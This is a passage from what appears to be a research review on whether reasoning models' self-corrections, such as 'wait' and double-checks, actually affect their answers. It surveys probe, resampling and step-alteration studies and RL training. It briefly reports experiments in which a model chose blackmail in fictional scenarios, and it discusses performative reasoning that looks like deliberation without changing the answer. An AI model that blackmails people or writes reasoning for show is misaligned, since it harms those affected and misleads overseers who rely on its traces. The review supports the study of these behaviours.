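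Further checks by the same method add less, because a model that misread the question the first time is likely to misread it again. The number of checks may also reflect how easy the problem is more than whether the answer is right. Six of the eight models stated more candidates per trace on MATH-500 than on either of the harder AIME sets, so repeated confirmation can be a sign of an easy problem that the model would probably have solved without it. This is compatible with the finding that wrong answers tend to come with more "waits", because those counts also include hesitation before the model states any answer.

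Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied redundant checks of this kind, which they call self-affirmation reflections. Their opening example asks how many ways three math books and five English books can be arranged on a shelf if each subject must stay together. In the excerpt, the model says it will double-check, multiplies 6 × 3! × 5! to get 4,320, and adds "Yes, that's correct," with no sign of doubt. The multiplication is correct, but the answer to the question is 1,440, because the two blocks of books can stand in only two orders, so the first factor should be 2, not 6.

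Liu and colleagues noticed that models were less certain about starting these passages than about starting other reflections, and might just as easily have continued with the solution. So they blocked "wait" whenever the model gave it a probability below a set threshold. Across five models, outputs became 8% to 19% shorter, and average accuracy on four math benchmarks rose or fell by less than one point.

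Those results are from the thresholds the researchers highlighted for each model, and some other thresholds gave worse results. The smallest model lost 2 points at one setting. Blocking one word also didn't stop all checking, since the model could still write "let me double-check" or start again with "alternatively". The experiment shows that many hesitant "waits" are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that checking is. Finding out whether such checks affect the answer requires experiments that alter the steps themselves.

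### Errors in a model's own text

Sometimes a model is able to fix an error but doesn't try. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed this by planting the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the second case, the model had to continue from the error as if it had written it.

Tsui defines the blind spot as the shortfall between the two conditions:

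blind spot = 1 − (share of errors fixed in the model's own text / share fixed in the user's message)

A value of zero means that the model does equally well on both, and a value of 1 means that it fixes errors only when they come from someone else. Across 14 models that weren't reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's own text, with no further training or instruction:

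| Share of errors fixed | In the user's message | In the model's own text | Own text, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School math problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder math problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the two sets of math problems. The models evidently could have fixed many of these errors, but without the added word they carried on or stopped. Some often returned an empty reply after the planted mistake, so "Wait" may help partly by giving the model a sentence to finish.

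Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B, which has both an ordinary mode and a reasoning mode, fixed 12% of errors in ordinary mode, 88% in ordinary mode with "Wait" added, and 84% in reasoning mode.

Every item in this test contains an error, so the test doesn't penalize a model that reconsiders every answer. Outside the test, reconsidering can also turn right answers into wrong ones. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted a small model to reconsider all its math answers, it spoiled roughly one right answer for every two wrong ones it fixed.

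The test also seems to contradict the finding that reasoning models repair only 7% to 19% of their wrong first answers. The results probably differ because the errors come from different sources. A planted error is often one the model would not have made, so it can work out what should have been there. A model's own wrong answers come disproportionately from problems it lacks the knowledge to solve, and a second look doesn't supply that knowledge.

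### Asking a model to look again

Much of the older pessimism about self-correction goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). It distinguished correction that relies on outside information from "intrinsic" correction, in which the model has only its own judgment, and later work still uses this distinction. Some earlier successes had used the answer key to guide the process, which helps a lot because a model that reconsiders only its wrong answers can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

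The "yet" in the title was justified, because the paper predates models trained to reason at length, and the small gains in Kang's traces come from intrinsic corrections. Still, asking a model to reconsider often achieves little. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and five models the same tasks, showed them their first answers and let them revise. On 709 multiple-choice math questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. Four of the models' scores stayed level or fell by up to 1.4 points, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. On a second task, guessing the rating that accompanied a movie review, people's revised guesses were closer to the true ratings, while those of all five models were further away. Most of these models date from 2024, but Tao and colleagues report the same pattern in two GPT-5 models.

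They argue that this happens because revision without outside information can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer. That claim is too strong for math. The jacket question contains everything needed to answer it, and the model corrected its answer from $50 to $48 by working through it again. More computation can help a model work out the answer from the information in the question, even if these models seldom managed it when asked.

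Open-ended work may be harder to correct, because there is no single answer to check against. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to come up with items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Depending on the condition, the models had to invent questions or find existing ones from elsewhere, but they could never reuse items from the test. Three AI judges marked the results. The models then learned which items had failed, wrote an explanation and some advice to themselves, and tried again.

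The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44% on the second attempt. But when a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time, compared with about 75% if the types of failure had been assigned at random. One model, o4-mini, picked a riddle about lily pads, reasoned that it was not part of the test, although it is one of the best-known items, and then defended the same choice on its next attempt. Trying again without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice, so much of the improvement may have come from the extra attempt. The judges agreed only moderately with human markers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

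### Help from outside

A failed test or a search result can give a model information it didn't have. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the field, classifies such sources as external information. These sources include programs that run code, search engines, answer keys and people.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared the two kinds of correction on a benchmark they call CorrectBench. The most direct comparison is of a method called Reflexion, which they ran with and without outside tools. These are average scores across several models:

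| | No second look | Reflexion, own review only | Reflexion with outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 80.8% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 86.5% | 67.6% | 89.9% |
| MATH (competition math) | 75.1% | 65.0% | 81.4% |

Reflexion made results worse without tools and better with them. But it was designed to use tools, so the version without them is a poor test of self-review. Other methods that relied on the model's own judgment did help. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its draft, raised the MATH score to 81.8%, slightly above Reflexion with tools. On coding problems, the best method with tools and the best without them scored almost the same. Each test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

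Tie and colleagues also measured how often correction makes a right answer wrong. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet right and wrong answers from three difficult benchmarks. With CoVe, a method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, it fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. With RARR, which looks up outside evidence, it fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%.

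Whether CoVe fixes more answers than it spoils depends on how often the model's first answer is right. If the model is right 60% of the time, CoVe fixes about 16 answers in a hundred and spoils 4 or 5. If it is right 90% of the time, CoVe fixes 4 and spoils nearly 7. At these rates, CoVe spoils more answers than it fixes once more than about 84% of first answers are right. For RARR, the threshold is about 91%. A stronger model would presumably spoil fewer answers, but it also has fewer to fix. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models in the comparison, gained little from any of the methods.

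Newer models need less help with simple errors. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took good answers from OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error in each. Some errors removed a crucial detail, so that a database command for deleting inactive accounts would delete every account. When asked to improve the altered answers, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of them unaided and 95.6% with simulated user feedback. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, feedback raised the rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. In real conversations where users had complained, Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89% with feedback, but the automatic scoring of these conversations agreed poorly with human annotators.

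The errors were planted in another model's text, and the request to improve that text was a hint that something was wrong, so the 86.3% does not measure how often Gemini would catch its own mistakes.

### When good feedback doesn't help

Even accurate feedback leaves some errors in place. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up nearly ideal conditions for correction in *Feedback Friction*. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model could try up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view.

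Detailed feedback helped a lot. With it, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But progress slowed after two to four rounds, and every model leveled off below the accuracy it could have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that accuracy. The researchers then had o4-mini classify the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. On four benchmarks, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to the model not using clear and accurate feedback, and human annotators nearly always agreed.

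On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. In one example, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, then chose wheat again after feedback hinting that it was a different crop. Wheat was a defensible answer, since the Green Revolution is usually traced to Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico. Some of this resistance may therefore be a reasonable response to a doubtful answer key, but that can't explain the math failures.

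A second look may fail partly because the model can still see its failed attempt and copies it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that use software tools. All six became *more* likely to write exactly the same tool call after it had failed. Most of the effect came from the presence of the failed call in the transcript. The error message sometimes made repetition less likely, but not by enough to offset this. Jiang and colleagues tried a crude remedy for a similar problem. They sampled 25 new answers and discarded any that the model had already tried, which raised accuracy, though not to the ceiling.

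The same thing happens with code. In *Seq@K* (2026), which tests how models revise their work after feedback, some revised programs were identical to the ones that had just failed, most often with DeepSeek and Qwen models. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) found large differences between models on text tasks even when the feedback was always correct and complete. These experiments use short, self-contained tasks, so they don't show how often a coding agent that can inspect files and run many tests gets stuck this way.

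A revision can also address all the feedback and still fail. In *Seq@K*, many revisions met every outstanding request but broke a requirement that the previous version had satisfied. A coding agent that reports fixing a failed test may therefore have introduced a new fault, which only rerunning the other tests would reveal.

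## Does the written correction do any of the work?

Some written corrections change a model's answer, mostly those that come before the answer is settled. Many later checks have almost no effect, and in some experiments the final answer did not follow a check that was right. To tell whether a correction affected the answer, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity or alter the text it writes.

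### Four ways to test a step

In the jacket trace, the model writes "Wait, that's wrong" and changes $50 to $48. The words seem to cause the change, but the model may already have been going to produce $48 when it wrote them, or it might have done so without them.

Researchers can test this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations (the numbers its layers compute as they process text). If the probe already predicted $48 before the "wait", the correction only recorded a change that had already happened. However, a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

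Researchers can also cut the trace off after a given sentence and force the model to answer. If it answers $50 when cut off before the correction and $48 when cut off after it, something in between changed the answer. *Drop the Act* (2026), a paper on training models to write less performative text, acknowledges that this method detects when the right answer becomes available, not whether the visible reasoning produced it.

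The other two methods interfere with the step itself. Researchers can alter it, for example by replacing the 48 in the jacket trace's double-check with 51, and see whether the answer changes. They can also delete it, then let the model write something else in its place and continue to the end. Repeating this many times, which is called resampling, shows how the step affects the mix of final answers.

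The choice of method matters most for checks that find nothing wrong. Probes and forced answers can show that such a check left the answer unchanged, but the model might still have responded if the check had found an error. To find out, researchers have to alter the check.

### Settled before the reasoning starts

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answers to look for performative reasoning, which is text that reads as deliberation even though the model's answer is already fixed internally. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps of reasoning.

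A probe applied to one token at a time predicted R1's final MMLU answers barely better than chance, so the researchers used one that weighs the activations from the whole trace so far. It was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the traces. To find out what a reader could learn from the text alone, they gave the same partial traces to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it to infer which answer R1 was leaning towards, without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

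On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, while Gemini couldn't identify the answer until later. On GPQA, all three started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarized this in a performativity rate, the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rise over the trace. A rate of zero means that the text and the model's internal state advance together:

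| | MMLU (easier) | GPQA (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1 fits the idea of theater on easy questions and real work on hard ones. GPT-OSS fits it less well, since its rate on hard questions is still about half its rate on easy ones. The rates also depend on how cautious the reader is, and Gemini's instructions favored "N/A" over guessing too early.

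Two of R1's MMLU traces show the contrast. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the model first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model considered how Python 3 differs and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

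Which questions are easy depends on the model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. Stronger models probably already have an answer to many everyday questions before they start writing.

Much of the text after that point is unnecessary. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

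### "Almost exclusively"

Boppana and colleagues don't regard backtracking as part of the theater. In their abstract, they write that inflection points, meaning backtracks, sudden realizations and reconsiderations, occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. Their figures for R1 on MMLU are less clear-cut:

| Inflection points per step | Highly confident traces | Other traces |
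|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realizations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 |

A trace was highly confident if the probe gave its answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Of the 522 traces, 215 met this standard. They had one inflection point every 50 steps, and the others had one every 22. Given the paper's overall rate of 0.038 per step, roughly one inflection point in seven came from a highly confident trace. For GPT-OSS, the same arithmetic gives about one in ten. Most inflection points therefore come from less confident traces, but "almost exclusively" is too strong.

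The table also doesn't quite test the abstract's claim. The "other" traces include any in which the probe's predictions were merely uncertain, such as one that stayed at 70% throughout. And R1 is presumably both less confident and more hesitant on hard questions, so the table links hesitation to uncertainty about the question as a whole, and a particular "wait" may still not mark a change of mind.

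Boppana and colleagues tested the timing separately by looking for inflection points within ten steps of a 20% change in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as it did otherwise, which suggests that the text reflected a change that had already happened. On GPQA this pattern disappeared. In GPT-OSS, inflection points seemed to come before the shifts. The results changed substantially with the window and shift sizes used, and the researchers concluded there was no simple pattern.

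A newer experiment ties hesitation to confidence more firmly because it changes the models' confidence and tests the effect. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) collected about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models and marked each sentence where the model proposed an answer and could have stopped. About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed it between five and nine times on average.

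After these proposals, the researchers had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 and calculated the average difference in activations between high and low ratings. Adding this difference to a model's activations could make it more confident, and subtracting it could make it less confident. In Qwen 3 32B, subtracting it right after a proposal raised the probability of a word like "wait" by 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 points. When the researchers added it continuously from a proposal in the middle of the trace, the three models made about four fewer proposals after that point on average, with little loss of accuracy.

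A "wait" after an answer can therefore be a real sign of low confidence without improving the answer. Such a check may be "decorative", but it isn't "performative", because the model isn't fully confident in its answer.

### When the answer stops moving

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* forced models to answer partway through their reasoning to locate the point at which they settle on an answer. The researchers cut traces from three open-weight models after every sentence and recorded the model's answer and confidence at each cut. They dropped the traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the results exclude the easiest questions.

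Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, the "commitment boundary". In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's traces, depending on the benchmark, but often only 13% to 23% of the way through gemma-4-26B's.

In many traces before the boundary, the model was confident in one answer and later switched to another. Those traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the models continued to hedge and recheck, but the answer hardly changed.

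This is partly true by definition. The boundary is the biggest step towards the model's final answer, so if a late check had changed the answer, the boundary would normally be at that check. In the jacket trace, it would probably fall within the correction. *Drop the Act* contains a similar case, in which a model first answers 1,200, then subtracts a dragon's reach and gets 200. The correction counts as real reasoning, and only the later restatement as performative. But the definition doesn't guarantee that so much text will follow the boundary.

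The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. The model gave its original answer 95% of the time when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and 61% of the time when they altered 20% of those before it. The comparison is a little unfair, because in the second case they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text in which to recover from the changes.

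Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found the same kind of idle text using a different method, the logit lens, which converts activations in a model's middle layers directly into predicted words. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the internal and written answers were aligned only 61.9% of the time. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had stabilized while the model was still writing.

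In the 314 cases examined more closely, the model's internal answer never changed during these steps. That is less informative than it sounds, because a step qualified only if the internal signal barely moved. The replacement test provides stronger evidence. Swapping the text of these steps for other text changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) seems to find the opposite. In nearly all the models it tested, the probability of the final answer rose, on average, as the model processed more of its own trace, and the paper concludes that these models do use their reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because the probability settles at different points in different traces, so the average can rise until the end even if most traces have a long stretch where it barely changes.

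### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written reasoning step affects the model's answer. They changed the numbers in a step by up to 3 in either direction, forced the model to answer immediately after it, and recorded the probability of the model's original answer.

They did this under two conditions. In the first, all the earlier steps are intact, and the test is whether the model needs this step when it has all the others. In the second, the numbers in the earlier steps are wrong too, and the test is whether this step can lead the model to its answer when the rest of the trace no longer does. With P as the probability of the original answer, the definitions are:

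- necessity = P(earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(earlier steps intact, step altered)
- sufficiency = P(earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(earlier steps altered, step altered)
- True Thinking Score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Take the double-check at the end of the jacket trace, "50 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 48", and suppose that the model gives $48 with these invented probabilities:

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
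|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 98% | 96% | 0.02 (necessity) |
| Earlier steps altered | 70% | 10% | 0.60 (sufficiency) |

The score is (0.02 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.31. Judged by the necessity term alone (0.02), the check would look almost useless, because the trace had already reached $48. The sufficiency term (0.60) shows that the check works as a backup, bringing the model back to $48 when the earlier steps are wrong. If the check didn't affect the model's answer, both terms and the score would be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

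The vertical bars remove the sign, so a step that moves the model away from its final answer can score as highly as one that moves it closer. The score also uses the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. A high score therefore means that the model used the step, but the step may still be incorrect.

On competition math problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, so these figures don't measure what share of self-corrections were decorative. The score does seem to reflect how much a step matters to the answer, since removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

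Some of the decorative steps look like careful checks. In one trace, a model calculates that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute 10√2 − 10 more accurately," uses more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005.

### Making a model use its own check

A model can also ignore a self-check that would have led it to the right answer. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which they altered the earlier steps but left a correct self-check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer.

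They then tried to make the model react. They calculated the average difference in activations between steps with very high scores and steps with a score of zero, and added it to the activations at the ignored check. At the layer where this worked best, the model now gave the right answer in about 51% of cases.

Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often a random change of the same size would have fixed the answer, which the paper doesn't report. In another of the paper's tests, meant to make models ignore a planted error, random changes corrected between 21% and 77% of wrong answers.

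Cleaner evidence comes from the reverse case, where a model had correctly ignored a step with a planted error. On one set of competition problems, adding the same difference to that step made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model follow the error to a wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change. So the activations seem to control whether a model uses a step, but making a model rely more on its own text helps only if the text is right.

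### Deleting a sentence

Resampling gives more favorable results for backtracking. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took ten correct and ten incorrect solutions to ten math problems, all written by a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on R1's output. They removed each sentence in turn and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Because a model often rephrases the removed sentence, they counted only the runs in which the replacement had a different meaning. They measured how far the final answers in those runs differed from the answers in runs that kept the original sentence.

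GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. One type, "uncertainty management", covers confusion, re-evaluation and backtracking, and made up 14% of the sentences. These sentences and those that set out a plan influenced the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. Sentences that verified earlier work were a separate type, "self checking", and had less influence. Planning and uncertainty management also had more influence than calculation and recall in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

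One solution shows how a single sentence can change the outcome. The question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model is on course to answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count.

Sentence 12 introduces a recheck, and in sentence 13 the model starts converting the number to decimal instead. Runs continued from successive points before sentence 13 are less and less likely to end with the right answer, but accuracy rises sharply once that sentence is included. The model then calculates that the number is 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. This conflicts with 20, so the model rechecks its arithmetic and identifies the leading zero as the cause.

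Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't show that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't yet done the decimal conversion and still gets the question wrong. The True Thinking Score has the same weakness, since it also forces an answer straight after the step. "Wait, that's wrong" contains nothing to answer with, so it would tend to score low, and the calculation that follows would get the credit.

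Much of the apparent conflict between Zhao's results and Bogdan's arises because a sentence can leave the model's immediate answer unchanged and still redirect what comes after it. The two studies also cover different text. Bogdan and colleagues analyzed only sentences from before the model's answer had converged, so they left out the late checks that other studies found to have no effect.

A written correction can also influence the reasoning that follows without improving the answer. In another problem from the study, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counted 187 4s and 98 8s, got a difference of 89 and wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence made each of several later checks 25 to 32 percentage points more likely, but the solution was still wrong. The model had missed one of the 4s in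 the units place, and the correct difference is 90.

### What the tests can miss

An altered step may have no effect because the model detects the error, as it might with "50 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 51". The necessity term would then be close to zero, just as it would if the model had ignored the line. The sufficiency term offers some protection against this ambiguity, but only if the model relies on the intact check over the altered steps before it.

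Changing numbers also works only for steps that contain them, so Zhao and colleagues deleted the steps that didn't. When they altered the earlier steps, they changed only the numbers, which left any bad plan or misread question in place. For a set of commonsense questions, they had GPT-5 rewrite the steps, for example changing "bookstores" to "train stations" in an explanation of where to find magazines. Most steps again scored low and a few scored high, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on changing numbers.

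Text written by researchers can be a poor substitute for what a model would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in fictional scenarios where a model might blackmail someone. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, a pause or an ethical concern into the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. When the researchers instead sampled many continuations from the model and picked ones that expressed the same idea, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. Experiments that insert a stock "wait" may therefore underestimate the effect of doubt that a model generates itself.

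Deletion has a different problem, because the model may restore what the researchers removed. If it repeats a deleted check three sentences later, the deletion will seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. In their scenarios, keeping planning statements out was difficult but had a large effect.

### The last line

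In studies that alter steps, a drop in accuracy can also reflect where a solution states its answer rather than where the important reasoning happens. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models ready-made solutions to school math problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24." Altering the last third of the steps reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 points, which would normally suggest that the important reasoning was there. When Garcia removed only the answer line and repeated the test, accuracy fell by 4 points.

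Garcia also combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often the same model gave the right answer:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Altered reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered much more than the reasoning above it, but this effect faded in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the right answer, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gave it 39% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B 94%. The confound may therefore matter less for a model as large as Kimi-K2.6.

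Where the answer is stated could distort tests of self-correction in both directions. A check that ends in "so the answer is 4.14" may look influential only because it repeats the answer. If the answer already appears before the check, the model may copy it from there, and the check may then seem to have no effect. In the octagon trace, "So, 4.14 inches" comes just before the "Wait". Garcia recommends that such studies test whether the model can answer without the solution, report where the solution states its answer, and alter every part of the solution rather than just one.

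Garcia also found that when these models wrote their own solutions, they had settled on an answer early in less than 5% of cases. The apparent conflict with *Reasoning Theater* may arise because the school math problems were hard for the model. Qwen 2.5-3B could answer only 6% of them without a worked solution, and Boppana and colleagues would also expect real reasoning on hard questions.

### Where the studies disagree

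Studies disagree about where in the trace the text that doesn't affect the answer appears. Zhao and colleagues found decorative and influential steps mixed throughout the trace, with later steps more influential on average. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that later steps had almost no effect on the answer. Part of the reason may be that later steps are more likely to state the answer, and a score that forces an answer right after a step would rate those steps as more influential. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same traces with the answer statements removed, which would help resolve the disagreement.

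The studies also disagree about what makes reasoning performative. Boppana and colleagues attribute it mainly to easy questions. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that the model family mattered more than the difficulty. Li and colleagues found large differences between benchmarks but no clear difference between their four main models. The boundary study dropped questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which may have hidden some of the effect of difficulty, but this can't explain why Gemma settled so much earlier than gpt-oss-20b on the same benchmarks.

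How a reader should treat a check depends on which cause is the main one. If it is difficulty, idle checks will mostly appear on questions the model finds easy, where its answer is usually right anyway. If it is the model family, one product's checks could be mostly idle and another's mostly useful, even if they read alike.

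## Why do models write "wait", and can training reward the appearance alone?

Models learn phrases like "wait" from their training text, and training that rewards right answers can then make those phrases more common. Training could also reward the appearance of care alone, in which case the phrases would no longer be a sign of a right answer. The evidence that this happens is indirect. AI judges can respond to such phrases, but this doesn't show that models learned to write them for a judge.

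### The "aha moment"

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. Partway through a problem, R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and re-examined its work. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that "aha moment" refers to the apparent emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier text. The introductory text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still reprints the passage.

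What made this striking was that nobody had shown R1-Zero how to reconsider. Its training used reinforcement learning on final answers, which works by trial and error. The model attempts the same problem several times, a simple program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others in its group:

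advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts the jacket problem eight times and reaches the right answer, $48, twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every word in the right attempts and lowers that of every word in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages.

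The calculation doesn't measure what each word contributed. If both right attempts contain "wait" and the wrong ones don't, training makes "wait" more common even if it contributed nothing. If all eight contain it, the two upward pushes and six downward pushes cancel out. A useless "wait" can therefore survive this kind of training, but it should spread only if it happens to accompany right answers.

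R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning in the proper place, but not for what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score the attempts because the model might have learned to exploit it, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated).

During training, R1-Zero's use of ten reflective words, including "but" and "however", rose five- to sevenfold. Some of that rise must come from length, since such words also appear in ordinary prose and the model's responses grew longer. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Its late arrival is weak evidence of when the model began to check its work, because the model could have been checking earlier with different words.

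### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Models can write reflective phrases before they have had any training on answers. In February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues reported a pilot study from Sea AI Lab, a corporate research group, in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They tested base models, which are trained only to predict the next word in a large body of text. The models answered 500 math problems eight times at each of ten temperatures, for 40,000 responses. The researchers told them to reason step by step but didn't ask them to check anything.

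Base models from the Qwen2.5 family used reflective phrases most often, including "recheck" and "try again". DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again", while Llama-3.1-8B used no such phrases. The researchers suspect that these differences come from the models' training text. They also note that most of the small projects that claimed to reproduce the "aha moment" started from Qwen2.5, where reflection was already most common.

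This undermines the idea that reinforcement learning created reflection from nothing, but the study didn't include DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero. It also didn't count "wait", because the word doesn't always signify reflection, so its results don't show whether the late surge of "wait" in R1-Zero was new. Kou and colleagues' results point the same way as the pilot study, since OLMo-3 already wrote "wait" more often after planted errors before reinforcement learning.

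Some of the base models' reflection did harm. In one response, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the right answer, x = 12, and then changed it to x = 4. In another, it reflected repeatedly without producing an answer. Liu and colleagues call this kind of reflection superficial and conclude that base models are prone to it. They also cite the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, most of whose reflective phrases appeared in incorrect responses. That count is weaker evidence than the examples because it doesn't account for how difficult the problems were.

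The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the proper format earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to finish in time and format its answer, and its responses became shorter. After that, it began to earn the full reward by retrying more often, and its responses grew longer. Retrying helps because the model can easily check whether an equation hits the target. But superficial reflections increased along with the useful ones, as expected from an algorithm that rewards every word in a successful attempt.

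### What sets off a reflection

A model may start to doubt a sound piece of reasoning because the result conflicts with its first guess. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, measured this guess by making three reasoning models answer immediately, 64 times per question. They then let the models reason normally and divided the questions into two halves by how far the guesses were from the final answer. Traces were longer in the half with the bigger conflict, by these amounts:

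| | Counting letters | Logic puzzles | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 42% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 21% | 26% | 32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30% | 21% | 43% |

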